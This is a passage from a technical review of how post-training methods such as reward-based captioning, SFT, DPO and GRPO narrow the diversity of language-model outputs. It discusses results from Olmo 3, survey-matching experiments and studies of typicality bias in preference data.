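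If the greedy caption scores 1.1 and the sampled one scores 1.3, training makes the sampled caption more likely, with a weight of 0.2. Another sampled caption might correctly describe a different part of the picture but score only 0.9. Its weight would be −0.2, so training would make it less likely. A good caption therefore loses probability whenever it resembles the references less than the greedy caption does. The method raised the best CIDEr score on COCO's test server from 104.9 to 114.7 (these scores are multiplied by 100).

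Wang and Chan then measured what this did to variety. They generated 10 captions for each of 5,000 images and computed a score called Self-CIDEr:

diversity = −log_m( √λ₁ / Σ √λᵢ )

Here m is the number of captions, the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of CIDEr similarities between them, and λ₁ is the largest. The score is 0 if all the captions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. Five copies each of two unrelated captions would score 0.30.

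When a model trained only with cross-entropy, the log loss used in SFT, its sampled captions were nearly always completely different from each other. After the same kind of model also trained on CIDEr, its captions were "almost always the same" and its vocabulary shrank drastically. People used more distinct words in 25,000 captions than any of the models did in 50,000.

Some of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping, because captions sampled from the cross-entropy models were often off-topic or not fluent. Two of these models scored as more diverse than people. But CIDEr training removed too much variety, leaving models far less varied than the human captions. Self-CIDEr is a rough measure, with a correlation of 0.62 with crowd workers' ratings of variety, but that is enough to tell "completely different" from "the same".

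Combining the cross-entropy loss with the CIDEr reward gave intermediate results. Wang and Chan got the best balance between accuracy and variety by giving the CIDEr reward a weight of 5. Larger weights made the captions more accurate but less varied. They also tried a retrieval reward, which is high when another model can identify the right image from the caption. This reward favours details that distinguish the image, and it led to a larger vocabulary than CIDEr did, but too much weight on it made the captions repeat distinctive words.

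### Could temperature bring the captions back?

Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, tested whether a higher sampling temperature could restore the diversity lost in training. To measure diversity without rewarding errors, they developed AllSPICE, which combines a set of captions into one graph of objects, attributes and relations and compares it with a graph of the human captions. A new correct detail raises the score, a wrong detail lowers it, and repeating a correct detail adds nothing.

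CIDEr training improved single captions, raising the CIDEr score of an attention-based model from 110.9 to 121.1 and that of a transformer from 113.1 to 129.8. A higher temperature made the CIDEr-trained model's captions more varied, but in every decoding setting that Luo and Shakhnarovich tried, the model had a worse combination of accuracy and variety than the one trained with cross-entropy. They found the same on a second dataset, Flickr30k.

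Adjusting the temperature worked well for trading accuracy against variety in the cross-entropy model. The table shows results for a simple version of the model with five captions per image. METEOR measures similarity to the human captions and counts synonyms as matches.

| Temperature | METEOR (accuracy) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Different words used | Captions not in the training data |
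|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.266 | 0.65 | 1,219 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.47 | 1,683 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.21 | 3,206 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 0.214 | 0.08 | 4,875 | 99% |

Going from 0.33 to 0.5 reduced accuracy very little and increased variety a good deal. Sampling the cross-entropy model at 0.5 also gave a higher AllSPICE score than the mixed objective did, and a higher CIDEr score for the best caption in each set.

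Luo and Shakhnarovich suggest that temperature couldn't repair the CIDEr-trained model because training had concentrated the probability on a few words and left the rest in a noisy tail. Suppose a model originally gives one good next word a probability of 60%, another good word 30% and a bad word 10%. After training, the probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%. A higher temperature makes the second good word more likely, but it raises the bad word's probability just as much, because temperature can't reorder words or separate tied ones. Sampling only from the few most probable words helped because it cut off most of the tail, but the results were still worse than with the cross-entropy model.

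Developers can get accurate captions by lowering the temperature of a cross-entropy model or by training on CIDEr. Lowering the temperature is reversible, so users who want more variety can raise it again, but training on CIDEr removes information about which of the less likely captions were good.

### BLEU rewards for chat models

In 2025, after finding that BLEU scores often match users' judgments, Chang and colleagues trained chat models to score higher on BLEU. They started with a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly about writing, and kept the 5,000 on which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote 45% of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest.

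The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks, with a reward model and SFT for comparison. All three methods used the same 5,000 prompts.

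| Starting model | Before training | SFT | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after some SFT | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked better than SFT for the two Qwen models. It did almost as well as training with the reward model, and slightly better for Llama. Human evaluators also rated the answers from the two methods about equally good. Using random numbers as the reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by only 1 point and lowered the smaller one's by 4, so the gains from BLEU weren't something any reward would have produced, as the gains in Choshen and colleagues' experiment may have been.

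These benchmark scores can't reveal narrowing, because they come from greedy decoding, which returns one answer per prompt.

Two features of the training could encourage narrowing: the choice of prompts and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A low BLEU score may mean that the model answered badly, but on a writing prompt it may only mean that the model gave a good answer that differs from the reference. Selecting the prompts with the lowest scores could therefore favour those with many good answers, where a single reference is most arbitrary. Dividing by the standard deviation can then exaggerate small differences between answers. If four good answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.15, GRPO turns these into about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. It would produce the same numbers if the differences were five times as large, so accidental differences in wording can change the policy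 as much as real differences in quality.

### Rewarding keywords instead of wording

A reward can follow a reference's content without following its exact words. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, call their version reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). A language model first lists the key points that an answer should address, then picks out keywords for each point from a reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. The content reward for one key point is

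longest common subsequence of keywords / number of keywords in the longer sequence

A common subsequence is a series of keywords that appear in the same order in the answer and the reference, though not necessarily next to each other. Suppose the reference's keywords for the flatmate question are "rota", "turns" and "fridge". An answer that mentions a rota and then the fridge, but not taking turns, matches two of the three and scores 0.67. An answer about buying separate plates scores 0 on that point, even if it is sensible.

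The order and the length in the denominator were essential. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long answers to include as many as possible, and its average score on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

The content reward is averaged with a style reward. The style reward comes from short programs, written by a language model, that check features such as length, headings and lists against the reference. Each prompt has three references, and each key point is scored by its best match among them. All three come from GPT-4o-mini, so they may well tend to give the same advice. Using one reference instead of three lowered the benchmark average by only 0.4 points.

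Qwen2.5-3B trained with RLVRR on 10,000 prompts averaged 31.1, compared with 28.8 with a reward model, 26.7 with SFT and 23.8 with a plain BLEU reward. By contrast, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU beat SFT on the same base model. The two teams used different prompts, references and benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random instead of picking hard ones. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

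To check variety, Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt at temperature 1 and computed Self-BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower means more varied. RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model 23.9, and Qwen's own instruct model, trained for chat, 23.7. They conclude that RLVRR doesn't reduce diversity. The plain BLEU reward probably scored 26.6, judging by the row order and adjacent quality scores in their table. That would fit the idea that rewarding exact wording reduces variety more than rewarding keywords does.

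This is a weak test, though. It uses only five samples per prompt, and the paper gives no margins of error for differences of a few tenths. More importantly, Self-BLEU measures wording, which a keyword reward doesn't constrain. The model with the highest Self-BLEU in the comparison, 27.1, had such a low quality score that it must be either the untrained base model or the one trained on random rewards. A high value may therefore reflect poor or formulaic text as well as lost variety, which also makes the result for plain BLEU harder to interpret.

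On prompts outside the training set, the model's answers were slightly closer in meaning to GPT-4o-mini's references after RLVRR than after SFT (average semantic similarity of 0.78 versus 0.76). That is good if the references are simply right, but for a question with several right answers, it could mean that the model has adopted one source's choices.

### Fine-tuning on answers from a population

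In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues tested whether SFT itself makes models less varied than the people they learn from. They first worked out where a difference could come from. Let p be the people's answer probabilities and q those of a fine-tuned model. If one repeated the training many times with different samples of data, q would vary from run to run. Write b for the difference between the average q and p. The average gap in collision probability is then

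average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σ b² + 2 Σ p·b

The variance is summed over the answers. The first two terms can't be negative, so they can only increase repetition. Suppose people give answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a collision probability of 0.38. Half of the training runs produce a model with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other half produce one with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The models' average probabilities match people's, so b is zero. But their collision probabilities are 0.54 and 0.34, which average 0.44. The variance accounts for the extra 0.06. Small datasets can therefore make models too repetitive even when their errors have no consistent direction.

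The last term can be negative and outweigh the others. A model that always gives each answer a probability of one third has no variance and a squared bias of 0.047, but its last term is −0.093. The gap is −0.047 after rounding, so this model is too varied. It gives too little probability to A, which is common among people, and too much to C, which is rare.

To see which effect is larger in practice, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random parameters were too varied when trained on the smallest datasets and too repetitive when trained on most of the larger ones. The first two terms accounted for most of the repetition in both languages.

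They also proved a limit on the gap:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

This KL divergence is the part of the log loss that SFT can reduce. A collision is an event involving two independent draws, so its probability can differ between p and q by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. The divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single draws, so the factors of two cancel and the bound is the square root of the single-draw divergence.

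If the loss gets close enough to its minimum, the model's variety must therefore match the population's. But the bound is loose: for the model with three equal probabilities, it allows a gap of 0.26, while the actual gap is 0.047. It also stops being useful for long answers, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. With an excess loss of 0.01 per token, the bound reaches 1 at 100 tokens and gives no information about longer answers.

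### Surveys and programs

The first practical test used four small chat models and three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies in the United States, and the World Values Survey across 22 countries. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then asked a multiple-choice survey question that the model had to answer with one letter. Skobelev and colleagues compared each model's collision probability with the share of pairs of real respondents in the same group who had given the same answer.

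Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too repetitive on every survey, with median collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. The table gives the median ratios for the GSS. The middle column shows the highest ratio after fine-tuning on any amount of data.

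| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest after fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

SFT can also reduce a model's output diversity. Qwen3.5-2B lost more than half of its effective number of answers when trained on a small dataset, and recovered them with more data. A developer who stopped at a few hundred examples could easily have concluded that SFT destroys diversity.

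The models' answers, as well as their spread, moved closer to those of the respondents. The median total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. Against respondents whose answers weren't used for training or choosing the checkpoint, the median ratios were still only 1.03 to 1.08.

The small amount of data needed is encouraging for anyone with only one reference per prompt. On the GSS, 3,000 examples come to about eight per question, spread over people from many demographic groups, so most prompts probably had one reference or none. The model could still learn the spread of opinions from similar prompts, as the theory of the log loss predicts. But all the test questions also appeared in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn the right spread for new questions.

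The second test used CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on accepted Python programs and had each model write 32 programs per problem. To compare two programs, they represented each as a tree of its operations, ignoring comments and names, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other.

On this test, the two Gemma models started above the human level and the two Qwen models started below it. Fine-tuning lowered the Gemma models' median ratios from 1.04 and 1.64, both to 0.97, and raised the Qwen models' median ratios from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00.

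The code results are less certain than the survey results. The comparison includes every model program that Python can parse, even incorrect ones, while all the human programs were correct. Before fine-tuning, Python could parse only 43% and 13.5% of the two Qwen models' outputs, so the ratios describe an unusual subset of them. Programs with similar structure can also use different methods.

### Which conditions led to narrowing?

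The number of references explains little of the difference in output diversity, and the training objective explains much more. Captioning models had five human references per image and still repeated one caption, while the survey models mostly learned from at most one answer per prompt and matched the spread of human opinion. In both translation and captioning, researchers trained similar models on the same data with either a log loss or a reward for closeness to the references, and the reward concentrated the probabilities far more.

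The log loss doesn't guarantee variety either. It narrowed the range of one survey model's answers when data were scarce, and even with plenty of data it teaches a model to reproduce the range of whoever wrote the references. Fine-tuning on answers from one or two other language models would therefore teach a model the range of those models' answers rather than the range of people's answers.

There is too little evidence to say how much variety current chat models lose when trained on closeness rewards. Judging by Self-BLEU, they may lose some under plain BLEU and little or none under keywords, but Self-BLEU can't detect a model that has dropped all but one piece of advice. A better experiment would train the same model on the same references with SFT, BLEU and keywords, sample dozens of answers to questions like the one about the flatmate, and count the different good recommendations.

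## At which stage of post-training does diversity fall, and by how much?

Developers usually post-train a chat model with SFT, then preference tuning, and often a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers can see where diversity falls by sampling from the model after each stage.

Kirk and colleagues made an early controlled comparison of diversity after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after RLHF. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF using people's choices between summaries. The RLHF model's summaries of a single post were much more alike than the SFT model's, measured by both wording and embedding distance, but the gap was small across different posts. A third measure, NLI diversity, which uses a classifier to judge whether one output implies or contradicts another, didn't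 differ meaningfully between the models.

In initial experiments on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between another pair of SFT and RLHF models. They suspected that their measures didn't suit long answers. SFT may also have already reduced the first model's diversity, because all its reference answers came from one language model, text-davinci-003. The comparison started from the SFT model, so it can't show how much diversity SFT had removed.

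Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which in theory should preserve more of the SFT model's diversity. Instead, both quality and within-prompt diversity fell, so the training probably didn't reach the theoretical optimum.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tracked output diversity from the base model to the end of post-training in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers released the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested topics. For each prompt, they drew 16 outputs at temperature 0.6 and computed EAD, mean embedding distance, the Vendi score and NLI diversity, which they omitted for code.

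The versions belong to three lines that share a base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data were about 2.3 million worked examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

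The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers in the base model to about 1.8 in both the final Think and Instruct models. Almost all of Think's drop happened at SFT, while a good part of Instruct's happened at DPO.

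### The role of the teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early fall in Think's diversity to its two teachers. This fits the theory of log loss, because two related teachers that were both already post-trained probably give the model a narrow range of answers to copy. Think then had little diversity left for DPO to remove. Instruct still had more diversity when DPO began, and it lost more during that stage.

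The averages hide a large difference between kinds of task, however.

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56% | −6% | −49% | −9% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75% | −3% | −65% | −11% |
| Complex user requests (WildBench) | −52% | −2% | −61% | −2% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56% | −7% | −47% | −15% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70% | −8% | −20% | −53% |
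| Algebra (MATH) | −63% | +5% | −10% | −42% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66% | −13% | −8% | −48% |

On the first four tasks, which are the most open-ended, both lines lost most of their variety at SFT. Instruct lost an average of 56% at SFT and less than 10% at DPO. Its large average loss at DPO came mainly from summaries, mathematics, TruthfulQA and a test of predicting a program's output. These results suggest that SFT is the main cause of the loss in both lines for a request like the one about the flatmate.

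Instruct's SFT figures need careful reading because its SFT started from the Think model, after Think's own SFT, rather than from the base model. Think had already lost much of its diversity by then. Instruct regained 85% of that loss on algebra and 89% on TruthfulQA, but only 12% to 16% on stories, contested topics and general instructions, and it lost more diversity on WildBench. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw SFT data from several models with diverse training. That is sensible, but Instruct's broader data restored the least diversity on the tasks where variety is most valuable.

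The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of teachers from the other differences between the lines. The Instruct data leaves out the reasoning traces and adds examples of calling software tools, and the two lines used different comparisons for DPO. A cleaner test would train the same base model twice on the same prompts and vary only which teachers wrote the references.

### Why RL-Zero kept so much

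The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity even though they were trained without a KL penalty, and without one the optimal policy may give only one answer. The most likely explanation is that training changed the models little on most of these tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the six models answered between 50% and 61% correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

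One RL-Zero model did improve after longer training on code, solving 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, on a single attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its correct programs were more alike than the base model's by embedding distance (0.07 versus 0.12), but almost as varied in structure.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly undo the narrowing from DPO. In this last stage, the Think model regained 4% of the base model's diversity, but the Instruct model lost 5%. On GSM8K, Instruct lost 37% in this stage, after DPO had raised its diversity by 21%. Removing the penalty is evidently not enough to preserve diversity.

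### More varied wording, narrower meaning

As with the story prompts, wording became more varied and meaning narrower on other open-ended tasks. The table shows this for PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contested and value-laden topics.

| Measure on PRISM | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD (wording) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance (meaning) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
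| Vendi score (effective answers) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| NLI diversity (above 1 means more contradiction than agreement) | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

Some of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each answer, because base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. The fall in embedding distance is harder to dismiss. A distance of 0.09 means an average similarity of 0.91, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.7 between answers that expressed different ideas. Similarity depends on the embedding model and answer length, so the two studies may not be directly comparable, but the gap is large.

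Think lost about as much diversity on news summaries as on two sets of value-laden questions: 80% on XSum, compared with 78% on PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA. It lost only 48% on WildBench, which Karouzos and colleagues also class as value-laden, though they describe the loss on value-laden questions as the steepest in the Think line. A reader who sees only one good summary misses little, but the loss may do more harm on contested questions, because a reader who sees one position may not learn that others exist.

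The measures can't show which positions disappeared. Think's NLI score on PRISM suggests that its answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected different views or inconsistency. The classifier compares sentences that occupy the same place in two answers, which is a crude way to compare essays.

### Does written-out reasoning cause the narrowing?

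Think models reason at length before they answer, so the reasoning might steer every sample towards the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting the model's output with an empty reasoning section, so that it answered immediately. They measured only the final answers, both with and without reasoning.

Switching off the reasoning barely changed diversity on most tasks. Embedding distance went from 0.09 to 0.10 on PRISM, still a quarter of the base model's, and from 0.20 to 0.25 on stories. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 28 on algebra. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

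Their results include an exception that they don't mention in this conclusion. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also rose for both sets of news summaries. But the summaries got worse. For Reddit posts, the judge preferred 12.5% of them to the reference, down from 38% and below the base model's 26%. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably came from mistakes. The conclusion holds better for stories and contested topics, where quality stayed high and the answers remained similar to one another.

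### Removed errors and lost answers

Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the diversity loss came from removing errors by measuring diversity among all outputs and among only the correct ones on six tasks. One of these tasks, IFEval, contains instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Between the base model and the final Think model, the embedding distance fell by 0.153 among all outputs and by 0.146 among correct ones. The fall among correct outputs was 95% as large, so removing errors explains very little of the loss.

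| Task | All outputs, base to Think | Correct outputs, base to Think | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.196 | 0.333 to 0.187 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.051 | 0.135 to 0.050 | 70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.089 | 0.196 to 0.064 | 65% |

These shares follow from the average distances that Karouzos and colleagues report, but the shares stated in their text are lower: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure looks like a mistake. The averages imply that removed errors account for 35% of the fall in Think and 38% in Instruct, so the text may have swapped that share with the rest of the fall. A separate measure of program structure also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP, with the average distance between correct programs falling from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct.

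On HumanEval, by contrast, they attribute less than 10% of the fall to narrowing among correct answers. This estimate is shaky because the base model solved few of the problems (1.6% in one of their tables and 18% in another). The method also requires at least two correct outputs for a prompt, so the base model's score may come mostly from easier prompts than the Think model's.

When correct answers become less varied, developers gain less from sampling repeatedly and taking a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models that both got about 49% on algebra. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think with its reasoning switched off. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied as Think's.

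### What the models gained

Post-training greatly improved the quality of single answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, stories by the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model's 97% of the time, and their answers on PRISM did so at least 91% of the time. The largest falls in diversity at DPO also came with large gains in quality. For CNN/DailyMail summaries, the Instruct model's embedding distance dropped from 0.22 to 0.08 at that stage, while the share of its summaries that beat the reference rose from 20% to 95%.

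Developers might accept that trade for news summaries, since most readers want one good summary. The later stages are harder to justify for stories. After SFT, Instruct already beat the base model 93% of the time, with an embedding distance of 0.28. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 97% and cut the distance to 0.20, a loss of more than a quarter of the remaining variety. The 4-point gain may understate the improvement in quality, because a win rate of 93% has little room to rise. But the judge compared only one story with another, so it couldn't penalise a model for writing the same story 16 times.

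Shypula and colleagues combine quality and variety in one score, which leads to a more favourable view of preference tuning. They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on their programming tasks and on 100 story prompts. For two stories with quality scores V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, the score is

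V₁ × V₂ × (1 − similarity)

Suppose an SFT model writes stories of quality 0.5 with a similarity of 0.2, and a preference-tuned model writes stories of quality 0.9 with a similarity of 0.6. A pair of stories from the SFT model scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. A pair from the preference-tuned model differs half as much but scores higher, at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.32.

Shypula and colleagues report differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, where 0.8 counts as large. For stories, preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on the combined measure (d = 1.54) and in variety of wording (1.48), but much lower in variety of content when quality was ignored (−2.39). Variety of wording also rose and variety of content also fell in the Olmo results, but this study used different model families and had a language model judge similarity instead of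 using embeddings.

For programs, preference-tuned models again had the higher combined score (0.77). When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, more of the preference-tuned models' programs did the same thing as another (−1.31), especially after reinforcement learning (−3.12). These results are compatible. Suppose an SFT model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. If 8 of the SFT model's programs work and 6 of those do different things, while 24 of the tuned model's work and 12 of those do different things, the tuned model produces twice as many distinct working programs, even though more of its working programs are repeats.

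Someone who plans to generate many programs and keep the good ones may therefore be better off with the tuned model, and someone who asks only once also gets a better program from it. The drawback is that when many people each take only the first answer, their answers will be more alike than acceptable answers from the SFT model would have been.

### Evidence from other models

All the stage-by-stage percentages for Olmo 3 come from one family and one size. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, repeated the exercise on OLMo 2 7B, an earlier generation from the same developer, with another measure and a temperature of 1.0. They showed ten answers to a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, one after another. If the answers are alike, the model should find the last one easy to predict after reading the others. Their score is

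C × a

Here a is the number of bits per byte the model needs to predict the last answer given the other nine. C is 2 raised to the negative of the average bits per byte needed to predict each answer without the others, so gibberish gets a lower score.

| Stage of OLMo 2 7B | 150 general instructions | 39 prompts with many possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
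| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT reduced diversity the most on both sets of prompts, by 32% and 23% of the base model's score. DPO reduced it by another 9% and 12%, which Khoriaty and colleagues had predicted because preference data tend to favour typical text. Reinforcement learning reduced it by only 1% or 2%. SFT started from the base model here, so the result supports the view that SFT can cause most of the loss.

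The size of the fall is less certain because the score also depends on how predictable each answer is on its own. Ten completely unrelated answers would score 0.48 if each needed 0.9 bits per byte, and 0.33 if each needed 0.45. So plainer prose could account for the whole drop at SFT, even if no answer resembled another. This probably isn't the main explanation, since diversity in the same outputs also fell on wording and embedding measures. The percentages still aren't comparable with those for Olmo 3.

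*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Ranking the stages by how much diversity they remove may therefore give different results depending on the measure.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied unrelated model families and measured the positions that models take rather than the variety of their text. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They then trained models to favour one side, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

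All three methods made the trained side dominant. With SFT, the models chose it on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The same happened on questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training, and when the models answered in their own words. One-sided answers to similar questions are expected after SFT on one-sided references. The spread to new areas is more worrying, because a narrow set of references on some topics can narrow a model's answers on others.

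Further training also made the models worse at arguing for the other side when the prompt explicitly asked for it. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Fine-tuning the model only to recognise the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left its usual preference mostly unchanged. A model can therefore have a strong default without losing the alternatives, although one-sided training tends to remove them. Ordinary post-training mixes many values and sources, so its effect is probably weaker than in these experiments.

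## Why do preference labels favour typical and majority answers?

In preference tuning, an annotator reads two answers and marks the better one. There is no written reference to match, so advice to propose a rota and advice to buy separate plates could in principle both do well. But if annotators lean even slightly towards one kind of answer, the reward model learns that preference, and the policy moves towards that kind of answer much as it would move towards a reference. Annotators may prefer text that sounds familiar, or more of them may hold one view than another.

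### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators favour typical text regardless of its quality. The paper draws on findings in psychology that people come to like what they have often seen and judge easily processed text to be truer and better.

To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They measured an answer's typicality by the average log-probability that a base model gives its tokens, and fitted the equation

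log odds that answer 1 wins = α × (typicality of answer 1 − typicality of answer 2)

If typicality made no difference, α would be zero. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival therefore won about 59% of the time rather than 50%. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as 17 to 19 percentage points, but that is the gap between the win rates of an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival and an answer one standard deviation less typical. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

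Even when two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may be clearer or better organised. Longer answers probably also score as more typical, because later words are easier to predict from the context before them. The regressions didn't adjust for clarity or length, so part of α may reflect real merit.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one under the base model in 52% to 62% of pairs. This tendency was weakest for summaries of Reddit posts, where the lowest figure, 51.6% of 2,500 pairs, is within sampling error of 50%. These comparisons didn't hold correctness equal, so they are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result. UltraFeedback, the one dataset that contains GPT-4's choices instead of people's, had rates of 57.5% to 60.2%, so replacing human annotators with a model evidently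 doesn't remove the tendency.

### How the bias breaks ties

If all acceptable answers earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps their starting proportions. Typicality bias makes their rewards unequal. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log b(y)

where b(y) is the base model's probability for answer y. With s(y) as the starting probability, the best policy under the KL penalty for equally good answers is then

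q*(y) ∝ s(y) × b(y)^(α/β)

Zhang and colleagues treat the base model and the starting policy as the same model, which simplifies the right-hand side to s(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens.

The table applies the formula to the flatmate question. The starting policy again gives 50% to a rota (A), 30% to a talk over dinner (B) and 20% to separate plates (C).

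| α | β | γ | A | B | C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 11 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.004% | 1.01 |

The rota wins only because it was already the most common answer. In effect, the base model's favourite answer has become the reference.

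The measured α of 0.57 doesn't belong in this table, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over tokens. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer, which makes γ only 1.06 at β = 0.1. Even a γ this close to 1 can have a large effect on the policy, because the probabilities of whole answers differ by enormous factors. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival gets about 59% of the votes, which corresponds to a reward about 0.35 higher (log 1.42). At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the answer's odds by exp(3.5), or about 33.

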